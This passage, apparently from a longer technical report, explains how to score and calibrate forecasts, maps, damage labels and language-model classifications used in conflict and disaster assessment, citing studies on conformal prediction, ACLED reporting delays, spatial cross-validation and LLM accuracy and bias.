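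Suppose two forecasters give the same central estimates for ten towns, and these estimates are off by 2, 4, 6, 9, 14, 18, 22, 26, 35 and 35 homes. Both give 80% ranges, which are scored by their width plus 10 points for each home by which the outcome falls outside the range, so lower scores are better. The calibrated forecaster's ranges extend 30 homes either side of the estimate and capture eight of the ten outcomes. The width adds 60 points, and the two misses of 5 homes each add an average of 10 points per town, for an average score of 70. The overconfident forecaster's ranges extend only 10 homes either side and capture four outcomes. The width adds only 20 points, but the six misses total 90 homes and add an average of 90 points per town, for an average score of 110. A third forecaster whose ranges extended 100 homes either side would capture every outcome but score 200.

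Forecasters often give several ranges at once, and the weighted interval score combines them with the error of the central estimate. Teams that forecast US COVID-19 deaths submitted eleven ranges each. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) grades AI forecasters with the same score, using 50%, 80% and 90% ranges. It ranks systems only within each question because the score is in the units of the quantity forecast, so a question about millions would otherwise outweigh one about dozens.

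Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 hospital beds with a narrower one centred on 80, when the actual need is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, ranks the forecast centred on 60 first because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the one centred on 80 first because it came closer. For a relief agency deciding how much to send, closeness seems the better criterion. The logarithmic score suits cases where a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful.

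A score that looks sensible can be improper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. The US flu forecasting contest used such a score until the 2018/19 season. It counted probability placed near the outcome as well as on it, which health officials found easy to interpret.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Weather services start each run from slightly different conditions. Machine-learning engineers often train the same network several times from different random starting points. If 39 of 52 runs predict that a village will flood, the ensemble's probability of flooding is 39/52, or 75%. For a quantity such as water depth, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the runs' estimates.

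The guarantee depends on the true depth behaving like one more run. If it does, the truth is equally likely to hold any rank among the 53 values (the 52 runs and the truth itself), so it would fall outside the range of the runs 2 times in 53 and inside it the other 96% of the time.

Real runs share their equations and training data, so their errors are not independent. If every run treats a burst levee as intact, all 52 may predict dry ground, with no spread.

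The Niamey data include forecasts from the European weather centre's 52-run ensemble, one of the best in the world. When 9 to 20 runs predicted rain (a stated probability of 17 to 38%), it rained 12.5% of the time. When 21 to 42 runs did (40 to 81%), it rained 48% of the time. Rain was more frequent when more runs predicted it, but the percentages needed correcting against past outcomes before anyone took them literally. This correction is possible for rain because there is a new outcome every day, but few regions have enough earthquakes or massacres to do the same for those events.

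### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases its ranges on a model's past errors rather than on the model's own uncertainty estimates. It works with any predictive model, including one that gives no uncertainty estimates. The common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps. Suppose a model estimates the number of destroyed homes in a village, and its users want ranges that contain the true number 90% of the time.

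1. Set aside 99 villages with known damage that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Have the model estimate the damage in each one, and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest. Say it is 12 homes.
5. For a new village, report the model's estimate plus or minus 12. An estimate of 40 becomes a range of 28 to 52.

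With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the position in the sorted list is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here, with 99 cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The proof is based on ranking the new village's error, which is still unknown, together with the other 99. If the new village is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 positions, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other errors, so the range contains the truth. This holds even for a poor model, because its large errors produce wide ranges. A 90% range requires at least nine calibration cases, since with eight it would have to be based on the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist.

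"No different in kind" means that the errors are exchangeable, so shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Errors for villages drawn at random from one region meet this condition, even if neighbouring villages resemble each other. The condition fails if the calibration villages have working phones and the new village cannot be reached by phone, or if the calibration cases come from last year's war and the front has since moved.

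Calibration can also fail through carelessness. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite images, reports that published maps often suffer from mismatches between stages of the work. For example, some mapmakers split training and test data by satellite image tile. The tiles overlap at the edges, so the model is tested partly on ground it saw in training. If those test cases were also used for calibration, the measured errors would be too small and the uncertainty ranges too narrow.

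Even when the errors are exchangeable, the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and over places. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage from any one set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Averaging over places is a more serious problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 districts are quiet and 100 are at war. Ranges that contain the truth in 95% of the quiet districts and 45% of those at war have an overall coverage of exactly 90% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45), but they miss it in most of the districts at war, where people most need them.

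*Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to forecasts of deaths in war. Most countries have no such deaths in most months, so nearly all calibration errors are tiny, and standard conformal prediction gives ranges that are too wide for calm months and too narrow for months with many deaths. The paper's method sorts the calibration cases into bins by number of deaths and calibrates each bin separately. Nobody knows in advance which bin a new month belongs to, so the method tests each possible death toll against the errors from the bin that toll would fall in.

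If a model predicts 3 deaths, the range is worked out separately for each bin of death tolls. In the bin for 0 to 9 deaths, 90% of past errors were at most 4, so the range includes tolls from 0 to 7. In the bin for 10 or more, 90% of errors were at most 40, so it also includes tolls from 10 to 43. The result is "0 to 7, or 10 to 43", which shows readers that a forecast of 3 has sometimes preceded a much higher toll. The user can fill the gap, which makes the range slightly wider. In simulations and on data from the Violence Early Warning System, a conflict forecasting project, this method reached its target coverage across the bins, but the standard method did not. Its ranges are somewhat wider, and it needs enough cases in every bin.

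Analysts can make the bins geographical instead and calibrate mountain districts separately from plains. If there are too few mountain cases for that, weighted conformal prediction uses all the cases but counts some more heavily. A case's weight is its type's share of the new places divided by its type's share of the calibration cases. If mountain villages make up 10% of the calibration cases but 50% of the new places, each mountain village gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each plains village gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The analyst then takes the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, including the weight of the new village. If the weights are right, this corrects for a changed mix of places, but not for a change in how hard mountain villages are to assess or for a type of place missing from the calibration data.

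Localized versions give more weight to calibration cases close to the new place. They assume that the size of errors changes gradually across the map, and their ranges are less stable because they rely on fewer cases. Another approach, whitening, removes the correlation between neighbouring errors. If two errors e₁ and e₂ have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the whitened second error is (e₂ − ρe₁)/√(1 − ρ²), the part that could not be predicted from the first error. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) applies whitening to conformal prediction. Like kriging, whitening requires first estimating the correlation, which is hard with few observations.

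### Places unlike the training data

All these repairs assume that the calibration cases include something like the new place. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma, who work on spatial modelling, proposed a way to check this. The model's "area of applicability" is their term for the part of a map that passes.

Their method compares places by the inputs that the model uses, such as slope, building density and shaking, and gives more influence to the inputs that matter most for the model's predictions. For each new place it computes a dissimilarity index:

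index = (distance to the most similar training case) / (average distance between training cases)

The threshold is the largest index found among the training cases, leaving out extreme outliers. The method computes each training case's index against cases in other parts of the data, as if the case were new. Suppose training cases are on average 4 units apart and the threshold is 0.6. A town 1 unit from its closest match has an index of 0.25 and lies inside the area. A town 6 units from its closest match has an index of 1.5, so the map should leave it grey.

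Kriging variance grows with distance on the ground, but the area of applicability depends little on geographic distance, so a town 500 km away can be inside it and the next valley outside.

Inside the area, the average error from the model's cross-validation (testing it on parts of the data left out of training) should roughly hold, provided the inputs capture what matters. Two towns can look identical in slope, density and shaking even though only one has reinforced its houses with steel. The index would be zero, but the damage estimate could still be badly wrong. Grey shading is therefore a stronger reason to distrust an estimate than colour is to trust one.

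### Correcting for reporting delays

An assessment of last week's violence needs a different correction, because many reports have not yet arrived. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many are missing. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is a database, updated weekly, in which human coders record battles, protests, riots and attacks on civilians.

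The database doesn't preserve the date an event first appeared, because any later edit overwrites the time stamp. The researchers therefore downloaded a fresh copy every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and compared each copy with the earlier ones. They limited the study to Africa and left out countries with fewer than ten events in 2023.

For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June contained 445 events, 51% of the 870 in the copy from 24 December. Across the study, more than half of the events appeared within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100 weeks. Some of the very late arrivals were old records that ACLED added in bulk, including 3,901 from South Sudan on one day in January 2025. The researchers removed the largest of these batches and treated any event still missing after 20 weeks as "later than 20".

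To find out which events arrive late, they used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians developed for the time until death. Here it describes the time until an event enters the database. The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that an event not yet in the database appears this week. An event with a delay of four weeks supplies four observations: absent, absent, absent, present. The model calculates the hazard π in week t as

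πₜ = 1 − exp(−exp(η))

where η adds up the effects of the week, the type of event and the features of the country. It assumes that a feature such as press censorship has the same effect in every week and that events enter the database independently of one another. Bulk uploads clearly violate the assumption of independence, which is a good reason for removing them.

Reports of protests arrived fastest, probably because organisers want publicity. In the raw data, reports of battles arrived quickly, while those of explosions and remote violence, such as shelling, were slow. But once the model accounted for differences between countries, battles and violence against civilians had the lowest chance of early reporting. Battles may have appeared quickly in the raw data because many take place in countries, such as Sudan, where events are generally reported early. If so, a monitor who applied the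 raw pattern for battles to another country could expect reports too soon.

Deadlier events tended to reach the database sooner. A first count is therefore more likely to miss small incidents than large ones, and the average number of deaths per event will look too high at first and fall later. Compared with closed autocracies, the hazard (the rate at which events not yet recorded entered the database) was about 19% higher in democracies and about 19% lower in autocracies that hold elections. Internet access raised it by about 5%, and national income made little difference. Reporting was faster where governments censored less, but slower where journalists censored themselves less. The researchers suggest that where journalists censor themselves, some events never get into the news, so they can't show up as delays. These figures describe only events that eventually reached the database.

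Separate models for Sudan and Cameroon gave very different patterns. In Sudan, most reports arrived in the first five weeks, and the hazard then fell until about week 15 before rising again. In Cameroon, few arrived early, and the hazard peaked around week 13. Events in Cameroon took longest to appear when they were roughly 240 km from the capital, while distance from the capital made no real difference in Sudan.

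The study describes delays without correcting for them. The usual correction is nowcasting, which statisticians used in the 1980s for AIDS cases and widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its simplest form it divides the recent count by the share of events that has normally arrived by that time:

estimated total = events reported so far / share normally reported by now

In the survival model, if the hazards in the first two weeks are π₁ and π₂, the share that has arrived after two weeks is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). With a hazard of 30% in each week, that share is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, so a count of 445 gives an estimated total of 445 / 0.51, or about 873.

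Without the correction for late-reported events, an automatic summary would show a fall in violence nearly every week. Suppose violence holds steady at 870 events a week, and the database has 75% of the events from a month ago but only 51% of those from the latest week. Software that compared the two counts, about 650 and 445, would report a drop of almost a third, and would report another the next week. Each statement would match the data available that day, so checking the summary against its sources would not reveal the mistake.

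The share of events reported early varies from week to week, so doubling every recent count based on the June 2024 ratio can give the wrong total. The 445 reports would imply 989 events if 45% had arrived, but 781 if 57% had. The mix of countries can matter even more. Suppose reports have arrived for 80% of events in a fast-reporting country and 15% of those in a slow one. If 400 of the 445 reports come from the fast country and 45 from the slow one, the estimate is 400/0.8 + 45/0.15 = 800 events. If the split is 350 and 95, the estimate is 1,071.

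A sound nowcast estimates reporting delays from many past weeks, separately for each country and type of event, and gives a range. It is right on average only if reports arrive at their usual pace. When an army cuts the phone lines before an offensive, reports slow down just as violence rises, and the nowcast will be too low. Its range will not account for this unless the past weeks included similar blackouts.

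### Putting uncertainty into words

Once a system has a well-calibrated probability, it must still communicate it clearly to readers. American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. It assigns percentages to seven levels of likelihood and permits two terms for each. The table compares these percentages with the median percentages that survey respondents gave for the same or similar words, as listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

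| Terms in ICD 203 | Range in ICD 203 | What survey respondents understood |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | "almost no chance": 2% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | "highly unlikely": 5% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | "unlikely": 20%; "improbable": 10% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | "about even": 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | "likely" and "probable": 70% |
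| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | "highly likely": 90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | "almost certain": 95% |

The two columns agree well for likely events and poorly for unlikely ones. An analyst may correctly write "improbable" for an event with a 40% chance, but a typical reader will take it to mean 10%. Printing the percentage next to the word would avoid this misreading. Software could easily do this, since it already has the number.

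The directive's wording rules make terms consistent without making them accurate. If a system's 90% claims come true only 60% of the time, a program that turns 90% into "very likely" will follow the table but still mislead readers. Evaluators can test the words as they would any other forecast, by checking whether claims labeled "likely" prove true between 55 and 80% of the time.

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the sources. A 50% chance of rain can come from thousands of similar days or from having no idea, but only the second estimate is likely to change much with the next report. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst would write, "The army has probably moved launchers to the border. We have low confidence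 in this judgement because satellites photographed only ten of fifty sites."

Separating likelihood from confidence has never worked very well. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) argued, in a paper with information up to April 2019, that the directive had never defined the confidence levels and that agencies used different criteria for them. The factors that determine confidence also largely determine likelihood. As the paper points out, it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain but express low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. A range of probabilities, such as "between 30 and 90%", would convey much the same information with less room for confusion, because it shows both the likelihood and how little evidence supports it.

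The directive's requirements on sources may matter more for automated assessments. An analytic product should describe the quality and credibility of its sources, separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. In the launcher example, the product should state that the estimate for the forty unphotographed sites is an assumption. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* warns that language models can reproduce a phrase such as "we assess with moderate confidence" without any record of which source supports which sentence. A reviewer could ask a human analyst who wrote that phrase how they had graded the sources. With generated text there may be nobody to ask, so the document must include provenance that the software recorded while it worked.

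### Crisis reports graded by uncertainty

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that separates strong claims from weak ones before it writes anything. The system collects Twitter (now X) posts about an earthquake, and a language model sorts them by subject, such as injured people or damaged buildings. The model then compares each post with an estimate from PAGER, a US Geological Survey service that calculates shaking, exposed population and likely losses soon after an earthquake.

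The model gives each post two scores. Plausibility, from 1 to 5, rates how well the claim fits the estimated conditions at that location. Confidence, from 0 to 100, rates how certain the plausibility score is. The model scores every post three times with different amounts of randomness, and the system averages the scores. It then divides the posts at a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50 and writes up to four reports.

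| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High plausibility** | Use for early briefings | Monitor or send someone to verify |
| **Low plausibility** | Possible rumour, or a local disaster that the estimate missed | Set aside for now |

The most interesting of the four reports covers confident but implausible claims. In March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a single high-rise in Bangkok, while the rest of the city suffered little structural damage. Posts about the collapse would have looked false next to a regional estimate. A system that discarded implausible posts would have lost the most important news in the city, whereas this one would put them in a separate report for a person to examine.

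The researchers tested the system on six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, using Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. They describe a collection of more than 200,000 posts, but the counts in their results add up to 28,681. They used entropy to measure how widely the scores spread. Entropy is zero if every post gets the same score and 2.32 bits if posts divide evenly among the five levels of plausibility. It ranged from 0.89 to 1.82 bits for plausibility scores and from 0.57 to 1.21 bits for confidence scores. A large share of posts received the maximum confidence of 100, which fits earlier findings that language models overstate their certainty when asked to state it.

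The reports differed from one another more for some earthquakes than for others. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the report on confident but implausible claims scored 0.65 for the 2021 Fukushima earthquake, a noticeable difference from the others. For the 2014 earthquake in Chile, the same type of report scored 0.91, slightly more than the 0.88 of an ordinary summary of all posts, so sorting the posts hardly changed what a reader would learn.

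None of these tests used ground truth. They show that the system gives different scores to different posts, but random scores would also differ and would come close to the maximum of 2.32 bits. Averaging also hides inconsistency in the model's scores. Plausibility scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3. Neither score is a probability that the claim is true, so neither can be plotted directly in a reliability diagram.

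A better test is possible because the earthquakes happened years ago and damage surveys exist for several of them. An evaluator could check a random sample of posts from each of the four groups and count how many were true. If claims in the "high plausibility, high confidence" group proved true 90% of the time and those in the "set aside" group 10% of the time, a relief agency would have good reason to read the reports in that order. Until someone does this, the labels are only a small language model's ratings of how well each post matches another model's estimate.

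## Tests of maps, damage labels and conflict reports against known answers

A score against ground truth depends on which cases the evaluator tests. For maps, the choice of test cases can affect the result more than the choice of model.

### Where to test a map

Most machine-made maps start from measurements at a limited number of places. Mapmakers with few measurements are reluctant to set many aside for testing, so they use cross-validation. They split the measurements into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been tested. Random cross-validation assigns measurements to groups at random. Spatial cross-validation groups them by separate blocks of land, so most test places lie some distance from the training places.

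Random cross-validation can inflate a model's score because nearby places tend to be alike. On the flooded plain used earlier to illustrate kriging, a model could estimate the depth at any place from the nearest gauge alone. Its R², the share of the variation in depth that its estimates account for, is the square of the correlation between the depths at the gauge and at that place. R² is 0.82 when the gauge is 1 km away, 0.14 at 10 km and 0.002 at 30 km. If the gauges stand in clusters, with a kilometre between neighbours, random cross-validation tests nearly every gauge against one a kilometre away and gives an R² of about 0.82. Yet the model accounts for almost none of the variation in depth at villages 30 km from the nearest cluster.

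Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large this effect can be. They had inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, which gave them the forest biomass (the weight of the trees above ground) in about 60,000 squares of 1 km. They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, on 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. Random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Then they divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and predicted the biomass in each cluster with a model trained on the others. R² fell to 0.14, and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average biomass everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes.

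Ploton and colleagues also removed all training squares within a chosen radius of each test square. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only a square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate variables were enough to place a square to within about 25 km, so the original model had apparently used them to locate the square and then predicted its biomass from that of its neighbours. Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa although both had good published scores. The researchers attribute much of this discrepancy to random testing.

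Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial tests err in the other direction. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 training squares, built a model, compared each test's error estimate with the real error, and repeated this 500 times. Random cross-validation came close to the real error when the training squares were evenly spread or randomly scattered, and was too optimistic only when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic in all three patterns, because it scores only predictions made far from any training data, while a real map also contains many squares close to training data.

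In every case, the error estimated from a fresh random sample of test squares matched the map's true error on average. Some test squares were right next to training squares, but this did not bias the estimate, because the sample contained such squares in the same proportion as the map.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) conclude in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that mapmakers who can't collect a random sample should match the distances between test and training places to those between the map's squares and the training places. When they repeated the Amazon experiment with more sampling patterns, this method estimated the error reliably for scattered, biased and clustered data. It still underestimated the error when the model had to map an entirely new region, where conditions differed from anything in the training data. The estimate improved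 when they counted only the model's area of applicability, the part of the map that resembles its training data.

The African figures show why neither older method is generally right. Suppose half of a map's squares lie close to inventory plots, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes, and half lie more than 100 km away, where the model does no better than predicting the average, with an error of 82. The error for the whole map is √((56.5² + 82²)/2), or about 70 tonnes. Random cross-validation would give 56.5 and the spatial version 77.5. A relief agency whose damage reports all come from villages along the main road faces the same problem, because random cross-validation would measure only how well its model works along that road.

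### Satellite foundation models

Some newer maps use embeddings from a satellite foundation model instead of hand-picked variables. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a year of satellite observations of one 10-metre square. AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, uses 64 numbers per square, and TESSERA, from the University of Cambridge, uses 128. Both are meant for mapping with few labelled examples, which is usually all that is available after a disaster.

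*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a hard task, finding old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. Four existing maps put the extent of this forest at between 20,865 and 64,146 hectares. The researchers labelled 1,016 forest parcels as old-growth, using records that forestry experts had verified, and 3,837 as younger. They scored each model by the share of flagged parcels that were old-growth, averaged as the threshold was loosened until every old-growth parcel was flagged. Flagging parcels at random would score 0.21.

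In a spatial test with no gap between training and test land, TESSERA scored 0.84, which was 0.08 higher than both AlphaEarth and ordinary features from the European Sentinel satellites. With a 10 km gap, its lead shrank to 0.04 over the Sentinel features (95% range −0.01 to 0.11) and to 0.03 over AlphaEarth. The 95% ranges for both leads include zero, so TESSERA may have no advantage in a valley without training parcels.

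Even with the gap, adding any of the three kinds of satellite data in the same test raised the score by 0.21 to 0.25 over a model that used only terrain and distance to roads. Unlike in central Africa, the satellites had recorded something about the forest itself. But the labelled parcels cover only 31% of the forest, because the researchers deliberately kept to clear cases and left out older stands that no expert had confirmed. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the models map those stands, which are probably where a mapmaker most needs help.

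Embeddings can also reveal location. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tried to predict the positions of 284 European solar farms from the embeddings of their panels. Solar panels look much the same everywhere, so a representation of the panels alone should contain little information about where they are. The average error was 180 km with AlphaEarth's embeddings and about 240 to 260 km with TESSERA's, compared with 380 to 390 km with ordinary Sentinel images. The Sentinel images are a fairer baseline than random guessing, whose error of 1,350 km is easy to beat because 81% of the farms are in Spain.

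A model built on embeddings can therefore learn what is typical around its training sites instead of the features it is meant to detect. This may have contributed to TESSERA's shrinking lead, although the two studies don't fully agree, since AlphaEarth revealed the most about location but TESSERA benefited more from nearby training parcels.

### Damage seen from drones and satellites

Even well-chosen test locations don't help if their labels are wrong. Ground truth for a damaged building is an inspector's report, but agencies seldom share those. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, found eleven public datasets for training damage models on aerial pictures. People labelled all eleven by looking at the pictures, so a model's test score measures how closely it matches their judgments.

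They checked whether such labels at least agree with each other. For 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, they compared existing labels from drone pictures with new labels from satellite pictures taken within days of the drone pictures. Both sets used the same labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, and one for outlines with no building in them. The people labelling the satellite pictures never saw the drone pictures. The drone pictures show details of 2 to 5 cm, compared with 30 to 80 cm for the satellite pictures.

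The satellite and drone labels disagreed for 32% of buildings when the researchers used the satellite picture closest in time to the drone flight. Most buildings had several satellite pictures, and the figure ranged from 29% when the researchers chose a picture that matched the drone label wherever possible to 36% when they chose one that didn't.

The satellite labels tended to understate damage relative to the drone labels. They included about 21% more undamaged buildings. Among buildings with major damage in the drone pictures, 2.4 had a satellite label of minor or no damage for every one labeled major. Only the number of destroyed buildings was about the same in both sets, probably because a collapsed house is easy to recognize from either height.

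Two satellite pictures of the same building received different labels only 7.4% of the time, which Manzini and colleagues take as evidence that labelling noise can't fully explain such gaps. That rate somewhat understates the noise, because their review committee looked at all the satellite labels for a building together and could make them consistent. The committee changed 24% of the labels, so a dataset without such a review would be noisier.

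Even the sharper drone pictures don't show water damage inside a house with an intact roof, so they can't be treated as the truth. Comparing the two sources' labels still gives a minimum error rate without any inspection. Two different labels for one building can't both be right, so if the labels differ for 32% of buildings, the two error rates must add up to at least 32%, and at least one source must be wrong about 16% of the buildings or more.

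A satellite model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would score 100% on its own test but disagree with the drone labels for about a third of buildings, usually by reporting less damage. If the satellite model were trained on drone labels instead, it would have to predict cracks and missing tiles that its images don't show. It could only infer them from features that tend to appear alongside them, and Manzini and colleagues expect it to predict more damage than the images support. They also point out that a ten-point gain in a model's agreement with its labels, normally a welcome result, means little when the labels are in dispute for 29% of buildings.

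Comparisons with inspectors are rare and small. The largest that Manzini and colleagues found compared a model's damage scores with 830 inspections on the ground. The model's average precision, the same kind of score as in the Romanian forest test, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the evaluators reduced the inspectors' grades to "damaged" or "undamaged". That is encouraging, but the score covers only whether a building was damaged, not how badly. Because it is an average over all thresholds, an agency also can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it uses. The other comparison, of satellite radar with inspections of 172 buildings after the 2020 Beirut explosion, found a correlation but gave no error rate.

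### Language models and conflict reports

Conflict monitors have to decide what kind of event a report describes. The distinction between a battle and an attack on civilians matters most, because fighting between armed groups can be lawful, whereas deliberately attacking civilians is not. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested language models on 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all dated 2020 to 2024 and taken from the conflict database ACLED. Each model read ACLED's short description of an event and chose one of ACLED's six categories.

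Four were general-purpose models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had additional training on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles read as attacks on civilians, Cameroon | Attacks on civilians read as battles, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 65% | 62 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 79% | 35 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
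| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 76% | 14 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 79% | 16 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94% | 97% | 2 of 339 | 1 of 362 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96% | 97% | 1 of 339 | 3 of 362 |

All four general models did worse in Cameroon, and their errors were skewed in the same direction. Gemma labelled 18% of Cameroon's battles as attacks on civilians and never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. One-directional errors don't cancel out in a regional total, and Gemma's mislabelled battles alone would raise a count of 362 attacks on civilians to 424.

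The additional training nearly eliminated this error. But the two adapted models were trained and tested on ACLED descriptions, which share a house style and coding rules. They may do worse on other text, such as a radio transcript or a villager's text message, just as a map tested near its training points may be less accurate farther away. An analysis of 20 events supports this worry. In 40% of them, a punctuation mark influenced AfroConfliBERT's choice more than any other part of the text.

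Muki and Owolabi also report a bias in favour of governments. In Nigeria, every model applied the label "violence against civilians" less often to events involving state forces than to other events, with gaps of 18 to 36 percentage points. These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because AfroConfliBERT has a gap of 31 points while agreeing with ACLED 97% of the time, so most of its gap must already be in ACLED's labels. A better measure is how often a model recognises attacks that ACLED recorded as attacks on civilians. Mistral recognised those by Nigerian state forces 22.5 points less often than those by other groups, and OLMo 12.5 points less often. Gemma and Llama showed no clear difference.

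Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Adding "violating human rights" to descriptions from Cameroon changed the category in four of six cases (66.7%, with a 95% range of 22 to 96%). In the larger Nigerian sample, adding "unprovoked" changed 21% of 114 answers and "using excessive force" changed 19%, compared with 4% for neutral edits such as replacing Monday with Tuesday. Some of these changes are defensible, since an unprovoked attack is somewhat less likely to be a battle. But an army or rebel group that writes its own press releases could exploit this sensitivity. The models' explanations would not expose it, because the general models usually gave a new reason when their answer changed but named the added phrase as the reason in only 8 to 18% of cases.

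The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In Cameroon, Llama's confidence was at least 90% for 64% of events, even after a standard correction, but its answers were correct for only 69% of those events. Mistral did better after a more flexible correction, with 81% accuracy on the 53% of events where its confidence was highest, which would leave the other 47% for people to check.

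Another test found that a model's answers can depend on the order of its instructions. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, asked four open models to classify who did what to whom in news reports. Under the classification rules, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. Giving the models detailed definitions and examples raised their average score from 0.46 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. When the researchers listed the same definitions in reverse order, 21% of the answers changed on a subset of 312 reports. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore applies only to the exact instructions tested, and anyone who rearranges them needs to test again.

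All these general models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a leading model would do with the same reports. The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the models never had to deal with a missing or contradictory report. ACLED's staff had already found each event, compared the sources and written a clear summary.

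### Humanitarian interviews

Stronger models did much better on a related task. In April 2026, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues tested 46 configurations of 20 models, including leading ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, 2026). Each configuration read 150 invented answers from refugees about what their camp lacked and chose the main need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety or discrimination. Two experienced people did the same, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements to produce the answer key.

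The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two people disagreed on 5.3% of the answers. They would have disagreed on about 86% by chance, so their alpha is 1 − 0.053/0.86, or 0.938. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an alpha of 0.922 against the answer key. Of the 46 configurations, 32 passed 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding.

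The comparison of 0.922 with 0.938 slightly favours the model, because the people's figure measures their agreement with each other rather than with the key. They agreed on 142 of the 150 answers. If the lead researcher sided with one of them on each of the other eight, they matched the key 97% of the time on average, compared with 93% for Gemini. But the key consists of their own judgements, which gives them an advantage over any outsider. These results suggest that the best models came close to experienced people working carefully, and may well do better than the overworked programme staff who usually do this job.

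Gemini's errors were mostly mild. In 6.6% of its answers, it chose a need that the speaker had described as important but not the most important, and it was plainly wrong in only 0.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 when it answered directly and 0.838 when it reasoned first, so turning reasoning off to save money could make an organisation's coding unreliable even if it keeps the same model.

Physical safety caused a disproportionate number of errors for 13 of the 14 models the researchers examined closely, a weakness that average scores hide. People tend to hint at threats, whereas they ask for food outright. Some weaker models classified answers that mentioned children as requests for education, whatever the speaker was worried about. When a person was turned away from a clinic because of discrimination, several models recorded a need for medical care. A camp summary based on such coding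 will report needs for blankets and meals fairly accurately but understate violence.

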